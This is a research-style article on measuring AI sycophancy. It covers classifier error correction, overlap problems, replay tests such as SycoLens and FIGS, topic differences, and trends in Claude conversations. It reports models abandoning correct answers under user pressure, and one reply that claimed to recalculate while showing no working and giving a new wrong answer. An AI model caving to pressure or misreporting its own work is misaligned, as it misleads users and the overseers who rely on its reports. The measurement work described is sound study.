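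Even with finer labels, messages that share a label can still differ. Fresh and Shin point out that the meaning of identical words can depend on what came before. "I understand your concern" may be sincere after a friendly exchange and patronizing after a series of dismissive replies. "Are you sure?" could be a request for evidence in a conversation about medication and a plea for reassurance in one about a breakup. A classifier that labels each message without its history would put both uses of a phrase in the same category.

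### Combinations that hardly occur

Comparing a model's behavior with and without a trigger requires a log that contains both kinds of conversation. Statisticians call this condition positivity, or overlap. It may fail when the trigger is one-sided framing, because people who ask about a relationship nearly always give only their own account.

Suppose that 99% of relationship conversations are one-sided. Anthropic's sample of about 4,500 would then contain about 45 that are not. Given the overall sycophancy rate of 25%, the rate in one-sided conversations must be between 24.2% and 25.3%, but the rate in the other 45 could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Labeling those 45 directly would help only a little. If three of them were sycophantic, the 95% confidence interval for their rate would run from about 2% to 18%.

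The 45 conversations would probably also be unusual. Someone who asks what to buy a partner for an anniversary doesn't give a one-sided account because there is no dispute. Someone who pastes in both sides of an argument may be exceptionally fair-minded. Neither kind of conversation shows how Claude would have answered an ordinary complaint about a partner if it had also heard the partner's side.

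More data would narrow the interval but wouldn't make those users more typical. A regression would still produce an estimate, but it would rely on data from other domains, such as career, where balanced and one-sided accounts may both be common. That assumes one-sided framing has the same effect on career advice as on relationship advice, which is what the analyst wants to find out.

Overlap is harder to achieve when the analyst adjusts for more of the conversation. Fresh and Shin note that if an uncivil reply never follows a certain kind of exchange, statistical methods cannot recover its effect there. In long conversations, almost every history is unique. Adjusting for only a few broad features, such as length and the number of previous objections, preserves more overlap but can leave more confounding.

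An analyst can still compare one-sided relationship conversations with one-sided career conversations, which requires s1 for each domain but not s0. The analyst may also find a narrower topic within relationships, such as dividing household costs, where some users give both sides. Otherwise, the analyst has to write the missing conversations for an experiment.

### How classifier errors distort the rates

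The problems so far would exist even if every label were correct, but classifiers also miss some triggers and report others that are not there. Sensitivity is the share of true cases a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other cases it leaves unflagged. False positives are especially damaging when a trigger is rare, because they come from the much larger group of conversations without it.

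Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations contain pushback. The model is sycophantic in 30% of these and in 8% of the others. A classifier labels pushback with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Invented example | True value | Value from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with pushback | 500 (5%) | 875 (8.75%) |
| Sycophancy with pushback | 30% | 18.1% |
| Sycophancy without pushback | 8% | 8.2% |
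| Difference | 22 points | 9.8 points |

The classifier catches 400 of the 500 conversations with pushback but also flags 475 of the 9,500 without it. More than half of the flagged conversations therefore contain no pushback, so the group's sycophancy rate falls between the 30% rate with pushback and the 8% rate without it. These errors make pushback look nearly twice as common as it is and make its effect on sycophancy look less than half as large.

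Pinterest uses language models to label a daily sample of posts and estimate how many views go to content that breaks the site's rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

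Missed cases make a trigger look less common than it is. On a public set of conversations with known disagreements, Huang's pushback classifier found only about 45% of them, though about 86% of those it flagged were real. A log labeled this way would make pushback look about half as common as it is, and would count the missed cases as conversations without pushback. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a language model monitoring customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the failures. In one part of the study the model reported no failures, which is almost no evidence about the true rate.

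### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, an analyst can reverse their effect. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the observed pushback rate is 8.75%, so the corrected rate is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 ÷ 0.75 = 5%, which matches the true rate.

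Correcting s1 also requires correcting the number of sycophantic conversations with pushback. The classifier flags pushback in 158 of the log's 910 sycophantic conversations, or 17.4%. The formula corrects this to 16.5%, or 150 conversations. Dividing 150 by the corrected 500 conversations with pushback gives 30%, again the true figure. This works only if the pushback classifier has the same error rates in sycophantic conversations as in others. It might not, since a model's apology and reversal give the classifier strong evidence that the user objected. The sycophancy labels also contain errors and need their own correction.

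*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to language models that grade other models' answers. It uses a smaller calibration set, labeled by people, to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels, confidence intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The correction stays valid if the behavior is more common in the real data than in the calibration set, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both.

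The correction makes the estimate less precise, though. If people label 100 conversations with pushback and 100 without, the corrected 5% in the example has a margin of about 5.5 points either way, even though the log contains 10,000 conversations. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would put about five-sixths of them on conversations without pushback, which would reduce the margin to about 4.3 points. They also tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one made directly from the same number of human labels.

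*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied such a correction after a model labeled 2,977 British police incident logs for signs that someone involved was vulnerable. The correction lowered the estimate for every type of vulnerability because the model had flagged each one too often. The intervals for the rarer types remained wide.

### Errors that differ between domains

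Errors of the same size everywhere usually blur the difference between two domains. Errors of different sizes can create one. Suppose that a model is sycophantic in 8% of conversations about finance and 8% about relationships, and that the classifier catches 90% of these. It wrongly flags 2% of the other finance conversations, but 12% of the other relationship conversations, because it mistakes sympathy for flattery. The measured rates are then

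- finance: 0.90 × 8% + 0.02 × 92% = 9.0%
- relationships: 0.90 × 8% + 0.12 × 92% = 18.2%.

The model appears to be twice as sycophantic about relationships, but all of the difference comes from the classifier. Correcting both rates with the average false-positive rate of 7% widens this false gap from 9.2 to 11.1 points, because the formula divides the gap by a number smaller than 1. The corrected estimates are 2.5% and 13.5%.

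Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro test, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. When two other language models graded the answers, Gemma appeared to be behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points, because the graders were much worse at judging its answers than Qwen's. Applying a single correction to both models widened the apparent gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but their intervals were too wide to be useful. Another method, which starts from the human labels and uses the grader's scores to refine them, correctly showed Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

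Fiedler recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each group, reporting both, and weakening the conclusion if they are poor or differ substantially between groups. Advice conversations would therefore need a calibration set for each domain. An overall agreement figure can't replace these estimates. In its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic checked three kinds of label against human judgments on 100 conversations and found agreement between 84% and 94%. But in the invented log above, a classifier that never reported pushback would agree with people 95% of the time.

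Classifier errors alone seem unlikely to explain the high rate of sycophancy in relationship advice, since Anthropic revised its grading prompts and checked some results by hand. If Claude were really sycophantic in 6.8% of relationship conversations, the same as elsewhere, the classifier would have to wrongly flag about a fifth of the rest to reach 25%, while making hardly any such errors in other domains. Smaller errors could still account for part of the gap.

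Dobi and colleagues advise drawing the validation sample in the same way as the main one, so that it has the same mix of easy and hard cases. Privacy makes this difficult, because Anthropic's staff can read only conversations that users have agreed to share, such as those submitted as feedback. People may submit feedback because an answer was unusually good or bad, so the classifier's error rates on these conversations may differ from those on ordinary ones.

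### Small strata

Dividing a log by domain and trigger can leave very few conversations in each group. About 950 of Anthropic's relationship conversations contained pushback, enough to keep the sampling error on Claude's susceptibility within about 3.2 points either way. But a domain with 1% of the advice conversations and a 15% pushback rate would have only about 56 conversations with pushback. If 10 of those were sycophantic, the rate would be 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 30%. Splitting the 56 into mild and strong pushback would leave too few to say much about either.

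Intervals should include uncertainty about the classifier as well as the sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether reviewers of scientific papers had made similar points, accounted for both by simulation. The researchers redrew their sample of 82 papers 10,000 times, redrew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity from their likely ranges each time, and took the middle 95% of the corrected results as the interval. They resampled whole papers because comments on the same paper are related. Responses in the same conversation are also related, so an analyst who counts individual responses should resample whole conversations.

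Williams and colleagues suggested oversampling for rare failures, and it would also help with small domains. Pinterest samples posts with many views or a high risk score more often, then weights each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection. Sampling and weighting conversations that probably contain pushback in the same way would narrow the intervals, but it would not correct the labels or add combinations that users never produce.

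## What do tests that hold the trigger fixed show?

Many of these problems disappear if the tester supplies the trigger instead of waiting for users to supply it. In a replay test, the tester gives a model a fixed conversation with and without the trigger and compares the responses. The tester decides which conversations contain an argument, so neither the user's distress nor the frankness of the model's first answer affects how often arguments occur. The tester can also write combinations that users rarely produce, such as a complaint about a partner that includes the partner's side.

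The design suits sycophancy because, as *SWAY* (2026) points out, the concept is counterfactual. Calling an answer sycophantic implies that the model would have answered differently if the user had taken another view, but a log contains only the answer it gave. *SWAY* therefore uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's stance.

The tester sets p in the crude-rate formula to 1 for some replays and 0 for the others, and measures s1 and s0 directly. Because the tester chose p, the results don't measure how often real users push back. They also measure the model's response to the tester's wording, which may differ from what users write. Starting from existing conversations, as Anthropic's stress tests do, makes the wording more realistic but still leaves the real p unknown.

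### A replay with one line deleted

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, built a replay test called SycoLens and ran it about 760,000 times on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay contains a question, an answer the model has already given, and a short follow-up that ends by asking for the answer again. The main set of questions consists of 240 short first-person accounts, and the model has to judge whether the narrator acted wrongly. The follow-up opens with one of nine scripted lines. In the matched control, the researchers delete that line and leave everything else unchanged. Then

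effect of a line = share of answers that change with it − share that change without it,

which is s1 − s0 for that line.

In one account, someone pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 preliminary runs and again in the control. When the user said they were fairly confident the act was wrong, Sonnet 5 changed its answer to "wrong".

The control is necessary because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers just because it was asked for them again in a follow-up. A test without a control would count all of those changes as sycophancy.

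### Stated opinions and bare disputes

Some of the nine lines state the opposite opinion, with varying confidence. Others dispute the answer without offering an alternative, from "Are you sure?" to insults. Both kinds would probably count as pushback in a chat log, but each affects different models.

| Model | Effect of a fairly confident opinion | Effect of a mild dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
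| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Across the ten models in the main analysis, the ranking by susceptibility to opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking by susceptibility to disputes (average correlation −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.21). Rankings were consistent across the different opinion lines (0.82) and across the different polite disputes (0.88).

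A single s1 for "pushback" therefore averages over two quite different behaviors. If users pushed back only with the two lines in the table, pushback would affect GPT-5 mini more than Sonnet 4.6 unless disputes made up over 77% of it. The same problem affects comparisons between domains. Pushback would affect Sonnet 5 more than six times as much in a domain where users state a contrary opinion as in one where they just say the answer seems wrong.

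Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found a possible reason in three small open models. They studied attention heads, which move information between parts of a text. One set of heads carried the user's opinion whenever the user indicated a preferred answer, however they phrased it. Switching those heads off greatly reduced sycophancy. "Are you sure?" worked through a different set, which suppressed the model's original answer. Nobody has established that the commercial models in SycoLens work this way, but the behavioral results alone justify labeling the two kinds of pushback separately.

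Labeling pushback as mild or strong may be less useful, because models can respond to a user's confidence in opposite ways. Sonnet 5 changed more answers when the user sounded more confident (18.5 points for a hesitant opinion and 31.2 for a certain one), whereas Haiku 4.5 changed fewer (35.6 and 10.8). Exact wording can also matter. Rewording the mild dispute shifted its effect on Sonnet 5 by 20 points, although rewording the fairly confident opinion changed the effect by at most one point for eight of the ten models.

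The results also depend on how the test asks for the final answer. When Huang and Zhang asked a yes-or-no question instead of letting the model reply freely, the correlation between opinions and disputes rose to 0.65. Part of this rise came from the model's tendency to say "no" under pressure, whichever way the question was phrased. Using only the version where changing the answer meant saying "yes", the correlation was 0.34.

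### How sure the model was to begin with

To measure how sure each model was, Huang and Zhang asked it to judge every account 21 times before the test. They treated an account as close to the model's decision boundary if at least four of the 21 answers disagreed with the majority. A fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on these accounts than on those where all 21 answers agreed, and a mild dispute had an effect about 37 points larger.

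Sonnet 5's overall effect of 25.5 points conceals an effect of 91.7 points on the accounts near its boundary and 17.5 on those where it had always given the same answer. The overall figure is much closer to the lower one because Sonnet 5 was sure about most of the accounts. Huang and Zhang write it as an exposure-weighted sum:

overall effect = (n₁/N) × Δ₁ + (n₂/N) × Δ₂ + …

Each n is the number of accounts at one level of certainty, N is the total number of accounts, and each Δ is the average effect at that level. The crude rate is also a weighted average, with weights based on trigger frequency.

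This makes topics hard to compare. Suppose that Sonnet 5 is close to its boundary on 10% of the questions in one topic and 40% in another, and always gives the same answer to the rest. If every user pushes back with the same fairly confident opinion, and the effects are the same as above, the overall effects will be about 25 and 47 points. The model treats each kind of question identically in both topics, but the second topic has more questions it is unsure about, so the overall effects differ even though the trigger is fixed.

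Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure certainty more finely, using the probabilities that a model assigns to the options in a multiple-choice question. They define its lead as

lead = log(probability of its own answer ÷ probability of the user's answer).

The "push" is how much the user's claim reduces that lead. The model can switch to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 can therefore overturn a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3, even though the claim has moved the model equally far in both cases.

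A low flip rate may therefore come from firm initial answers instead of resistance to the user. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training and found that later training made the models firmer. To separate the two explanations, they compared different claims on questions where the lead was similar in size.

But when a user objected and named another answer, most of the models that had been through later training gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. In SycoLens, by contrast, nine of the ten models were clearly easier to move near their boundaries, and the tenth, Claude Opus 5, did not move at any level of certainty. The studies used different models and questions, so analysts who want to adjust for certainty should measure its effect on the model they are studying.

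### Justified and unjustified changes of mind

The moral accounts in SycoLens have no agreed answers, so Huang and Zhang could measure only whether a verdict changed, not whether it improved. Their arithmetic problems have correct answers, and two Claude models behaved very differently on them.

When a user disagreed, Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated. The share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% in the control to 70–91% under four of the six polite lines, and at least 84% of those replies ended with the correct answer. Under a mild dispute, it abandoned wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually gave in without recalculating. Faced with a contrary opinion, it abandoned right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones. One of its replies claimed to recalculate carefully but showed no working and gave a new wrong number that fitted the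 user's view.

A flip rate counts Sonnet 4.6's corrections the same way as Haiku 4.5's capitulations. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replaces it with four rates (sycophancy, regression, correction and self-correction), which depend on whether the first answer, the user's opinion and the final answer were right. The four rates are a clear improvement when the questions have an answer key.

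But Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a model should be judged by the evidence it had at the time rather than by whether its new answer is correct, since good evidence can support a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can be right. They compared how often models adopted an answer asserted by the user with how often they adopted one from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. In half of the cases, the model had started with the right answer and the assertion was wrong. In the other half, the model had started with a wrong answer and the assertion was right.

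Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it was also far less responsive to trustworthy sources. Some of that resistance may be sensible, because the source was wrong in half of the cases. Still, a model could appear less susceptible to pushback just because it rarely changes its answer for any reason.

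Telling models not to defer to users made them defer less, but it also made them less responsive to reliable sources. Among the commercial models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found a similar trade-off with several methods, some applied during training and others during use. A fall in s1 is therefore better evidence of progress if the model still changes its answers when given good reasons.

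In advice conversations, a tester usually has to decide without an answer key what counts as a good reason for the model to change its position. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, gives the example of a manager who believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should maintain that nobody has shown intent if the manager only insists, but it should change its position if the manager produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it.

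Pulipaka and colleagues applied a measure based on changes of position to 55 conversations in which the user supplied new evidence. It flagged 25, but in 14 of those the model had responded properly to the evidence. It also missed nine conversations in which the model had accommodated the user too much without changing its position. In their main tests, every model changed its position when the evidence required it. This is more reassuring than the results for Opus 5, perhaps because a verified confession is stronger evidence than an expert's unexplained opinion.

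### When the script is confounded

Two scripts being compared must differ only in the feature being studied. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that SycEval, one of the benchmarks that disagree about Gemini, did not meet this condition.

On mathematics questions, SycEval found sycophancy in 56.52% of cases when the objection came after the model's answer and 61.75% when it came before. SycEval attributed the difference to timing, but in the two milder of its four levels of objection, the two versions also differed in whether they named an answer. The objection made in advance had to name one, because the model had not yet said anything to dispute, while the objection made afterward told the model that it was wrong without naming an alternative.

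Gupta and colleagues wrote the missing version of the objection, which comes after the model's answer and names an alternative. Comparing it with SycEval's original later objection isolates the effect of naming an alternative, and comparing it with the earlier objection isolates the effect of timing. The table shows how naming and timing each changed the share of responses that followed the user's assertion.

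| Model and format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 points | −33.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 points | +20.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 points | −14.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 points | +5.7 points (not significant) |

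Naming an answer had a large effect in every row, reaching 49.5 points for Llama's free-form answers to the mildest objection. When naming was held equal, early objections produced less sycophancy than late ones in three of the five comparisons, the opposite of what SycEval reported. In the free-form test of Llama, the effect of naming almost disappeared at the two stronger levels, where SycEval's scripts already named an answer both before and after the model's reply. This is good evidence that naming was responsible for SycEval's result.

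The audit shows that SycEval's comparison cannot isolate timing for any model, because the flaw is in the script. It doesn't show how much of SycEval's published gap came from naming, because SycEval tested commercial models while Gupta and colleagues tested three small open ones, and that gap combines all four levels of objection.

Details that seem irrelevant can also matter. SycEval's objection includes an instruction to answer concisely. Moving that instruction to the original question reduced the share of correct free-form answers that Llama abandoned from 54.7% to 42.8%, but hardly changed how often it accepted corrections. The move made no meaningful difference to Qwen3-4B. A comparison of the two models could therefore depend on where the tester puts an instruction about length.

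### Do topics differ under similar pressure?

In Anthropic's figures, more frequent pushback explained little of the gap, which implies that Claude responds differently in relationship conversations. Two studies compare topics in tests where the researchers supplied the pressure. Both found large differences between topics, and in both the models were more sycophantic about relationships than about health.

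| Topic | Failed conversations in FIGS (8 models) | Reversed judgments in the preference test (17 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | 57% | – |
| Intimate relationships | 56% | 32% |
| Work | 56% | 32% |
| Education | – | 39% |
| Health | 40% (with finance and law) | 13% |
| Science and technology | 30% | – |
| Environment | – | 7% |

#### FIGS

In FIGS, a language model plays the user and sends five messages, following a plan but adapting it to the replies. Another model reads the whole conversation and judges whether the assistant was sycophantic. This puts much more pressure on a model than a single scripted line. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays on SycoLens's main question set, but it failed 27% of the FIGS conversations. FIGS also counts excessive praise and unfair blame, so the two figures measure different things. But 94% of the failures that the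 judge cited came after the first reply, which suggests that sustained pressure matters.

The 390 sycophancy scenarios cover six domains, with about 65 in each. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 27-point gap between family and science, because the margin of error on that gap would be only about 16 points even if all eight models had failed on exactly the same scenarios. The 17-point gap between family on one side and health, finance and law on the other could more easily be due to chance.

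Pulipaka and colleagues balanced several features across the domains, so each has almost the same mix of rules for the model to break and of low-, medium- and high-severity scenarios. Little is at stake and the user accepts correction in low-severity scenarios, while high-severity ones have serious consequences and a user who presses repeatedly. Yet the average failure rate was 46.5% at low severity and 48.6% at high severity. If severity hardly predicts failure, balancing it across domains does little to make them equally difficult.

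The researchers did not equalize difficulty in any other way either. They wrote two candidate scenarios for each combination of domain, rule and severity, tried both on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and kept the one it failed, choosing at random if it failed both or neither. This can enlarge a gap between domains. If the model would fail 15% of candidates in one domain and 35% in another, it would fail at least one of two independent candidates in about 28% and 58% of pairs, respectively. A 20-point gap among the candidates would become a 30-point gap in the trial runs of the selected scenarios. The effect on later runs would be smaller, because a model often passes a scenario on one attempt and fails it on another. It would be smaller still for models that fail different scenarios.

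The scenarios probably also differ in how one-sided their framing is. Pulipaka and colleagues based them loosely on posts from online forums. Of the 81 posts for the family domain, 16 came from r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, while none of the science posts did. A simulated user in a family scenario may therefore be more likely to ask for a judgment of someone who isn't there. Pulipaka and colleagues explain the gap differently: technical questions give a model facts to check, whereas family questions involve feelings and loyalties. This is plausible, and would mean that part of the gap comes from how firmly the available evidence lets a model hold its position.

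#### The preference test

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, controlled the user's words much more tightly. They chose 50 everyday choices in each of 12 domains and asked every model 30 times whether each choice was good or bad. They kept a choice if at least 80% of the model's answers agreed. In a new conversation, a user expressed a preference that opposed the model's judgment in a simple sentence, such as "I prefer [choice]", and asked the same question. They counted a response as sycophantic if it reversed the model's usual judgment.

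All 12 domains used the same sentence templates, so neither the frequency nor the wording of the trigger can explain why judgments about education reversed much more often than those about the environment. The 80% filter also removed choices on which the model had no stable view, but Jiang and colleagues did not match the domains on certainty above that threshold.

The remaining differences could still be large. A model that gives the same judgment 98% of the time will usually give it in all 30 trials, as will one that gives it 99.99% of the time. But by Yao and colleagues' measure, their leads are about 3.9 and 9.2, so a push of 5 would reverse the first judgment but not the second. If models have a much larger lead for judging littering bad than for their judgments about studying abroad, the same sentence will reverse more judgments about education.

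Some of the reversals may not be sycophantic. Jiang and colleagues treat a user's preference as irrelevant. That is reasonable for littering, which does not become better because someone likes it, but whether studying abroad is good for a particular person depends partly on whether they want to go. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models keep their judgment where there is a widely shared norm and reverse it where users seem entitled to their own preference. If so, some of the reversals in education and relationships are justified, and the true differences in sycophancy are smaller than those in the table.

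#### What the topic differences add

Despite these problems, the two studies are useful evidence that susceptibility differs by topic. The researchers applied pressure in every topic, so the gaps cannot come from users in some topics applying it more often. The studies therefore support the conclusion from Anthropic's figures with a different kind of evidence.

The evidence about Claude's relationship advice is weaker. Jiang and colleagues tested no Claude models, and Pulipaka and colleagues tested only one, Claude Fable 5.1. The second study's domain figures are averages across all eight models, although it reports that the ranking was consistent across them. Relationships don't stand out from work in either study, but career advice is among the domains where Claude's real conversations averaged only about 7% sycophancy. This may be because the tests select workplace conflicts, while many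 people who ask Claude about their careers just want help choosing a job.

Matching topics on difficulty would sometimes remove part of the effect a tester wants to measure. If relationship questions make a model less sure of its answer, that uncertainty is a mediator and belongs in the topic's total effect. Measuring the total effect requires questions that are typical of what people ask. FIGS overrepresents scenarios that made a model fail, and the preference test uses choices the researchers selected, so neither estimates that effect well.

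To find out whether the subject matters apart from uncertainty, a tester could write the same dispute in two settings, such as an unpaid loan between partners and one between business associates. The tester would check that the model was equally sure of its answer in both, push back in the same words, and compare each response with a control. If the model still gave way more readily in the dispute between partners, that would be much stronger evidence that the relationship subject was the cause.

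## Can a difference between models or months be read as a change in the model?

A sycophancy rate can rise from one month to the next for the same reasons that it differs between topics. For example, if users push back more often, the overall rate goes up even though the model hasn't changed. Comparing two models has the same problem when different people use the models, or when the same people use them for different things.

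### Changes in who uses a model

The mix of users can change quickly. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. In that time, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the shift came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones from the start. The study also followed about 12,000 individual users, whose habits hardly changed. The changes in the whole population were about three times as large as the changes within individuals.

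*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) also reports that users' prompts change considerably over time, and compares prompts across user groups and regions.

Conditional rates don't fully solve this, because different users can respond differently to the same model. *RAW* (2026) estimates how much a refusal reduces the chance that a user re-engages with a chatbot. For GPT-4o, the reduction was 7.6 percentage points in general traffic from WildChat and 2.9 points in a sample with more risky requests. Both figures come from the same fixed version of the model, but if they had come from two different models, they would have looked like evidence that one handles refusals much better.

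### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest published study of this kind, analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It measured "disempowerment potential", which is broader than sycophancy and means that a conversation could lead the user to believe something false, adopt moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. The study measured potential because a transcript seldom shows a person's values or what the person did afterward.

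Claude Opus 4.5 rated each kind of potential as absent, mild, moderate or severe. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe rating, compared with about 5% each for healthcare and for society and culture. The share was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Severe cases were rare everywhere. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations.

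The ratings depend partly on what the user does. For example, potential distortion of moral judgment counts as moderate when the user regularly asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong. Potential distortion of action counts as severe when the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. If more people began asking Claude to make such decisions, the measured rate could rise even if Claude responded to each request as before.

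Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", including how vulnerable the user was and how much they depended on Claude. Disempowerment potential became more common as vulnerability and dependence became more severe. This is probably strong evidence that some users are at greater risk, but the measures overlap. A user who takes most of their problems to Claude scores highly on dependence, and the same behavior can count toward the potential distortion of action, so the definitions alone create some association between the two.

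Most users in the flagged conversations asked for validation or instructions and accepted what Claude gave them. They rarely pushed back, though they did so somewhat more often when Claude was directing their actions than when it was making moral judgments. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's advice study, where sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back as when they didn't.

The screening step is part of the explanation. Before the detailed ratings, Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations that were clearly just practical use of a tool. Its instructions list pushing back on Claude's suggestions as a sign of healthy use, and so as a reason to exclude a conversation, and list the absence of pushback as a pattern to watch for. Screening therefore made pushback less common among the remaining conversations, though it may not have removed many relevant ones, because Haiku was supposed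 to keep any doubtful case.

The two results would be compatible even without the screening, because a trigger can double the rate of a behavior and still be absent from most cases of it. The share of flagged conversations that contain pushback is therefore different from susceptibility to pushback. By the advice study's figures, only about 27% of the sycophantic conversations would contain pushback.

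### Why did the rate rise during 2025?

Sharma and colleagues studied changes over time using conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer than ordinary Claude chats. The sample contained 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 43,000 from each full month.

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues did not attribute the increase to any one cause. The new models are an obvious possible cause, because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about that time, but the rate continued to rise over several months instead of jumping when the models came out.

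They ruled out a change in the mix of topics as the whole explanation for the increase. All six of the highest-risk topics became more common, which would raise the overall rate even if nothing else changed, but the rates within those topics also rose. The change in topics could still account for part of the increase, and the mix of conversations within each topic may also have changed. For example, a conversation about planning a wedding and one about leaving an abusive partner both fall under relationships.

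User vulnerability rose more than any other amplifying factor. Sharma and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. People may have been having a harder time, though the researchers think a steady trend of that kind is unlikely. Users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems. Or the mix of people who rate conversations may have changed. If better models made fewer coding mistakes, for example, fewer programmers would have had a reason to complain, and emotional conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated.

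The published ratings allow a partial check on that last explanation. Flagged conversations received a thumbs up more often than average, and the share of thumbs up in the data rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025. Even if every flagged conversation had received a thumbs up, this shift would have raised the flagged rate by only about a tenth, provided the flagged rate within each rating group stayed the same. Between May and June the share rose only from 81.5% to 82.3%, so a change in the balance of ratings does not explain the sharp increase around June, though a change in who gave the ratings still might.

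Comparing months can also produce strong correlations that mean little. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations about mental health were more popular in months when their disempowerment rate was higher, with a correlation of 0.92. We would expect this if users prefer disempowering conversations, but we would also expect it of any two quantities that both rose over the same 14 months. For software development, which became less popular as its rate rose, the correlation was −0.92. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate user preference from other explanations.

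Different data would help to test each explanation.

| Possible cause of the rise | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Newer models respond differently | Old and new models' responses to the same saved conversations |
| New users brought different problems | Rates among people who used Claude throughout the period |
| Users disclosed more | Surveys that measure users' distress separately from what they tell Claude |
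| Different people gave ratings | A random sample of unrated conversations from the same months |

None of these would be enough alone. People who used Claude throughout 2025 also received the new models, so a rise among them could reflect a change in the models or in their own habits. Replaying saved conversations would help tell which. The random sample is probably no longer possible for past months because Anthropic keeps chats for a limited time. The company could avoid this problem in future by keeping monthly counts of each combination of topic, trigger and behavior, which would not require it to keep the conversations.

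Comparing models within a single month removes seasonal effects but not differences between their users. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ between companies partly because different models attract different kinds of people. They published their classification prompts so that other companies could at least measure the same thing.

### Randomly assigning users to models

The usual solution is an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns some users to one model and others to another during the same period. With enough users, the two groups will have about the same mix of topics, levels of distress and argumentative habits. News events and holidays will affect both groups equally. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance comes from the models.

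OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5's main chat model than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users. OpenAI based these figures on a random sample of responses and described them as preliminary. It did not publish the underlying rates, so the reductions cannot be converted into percentage points.

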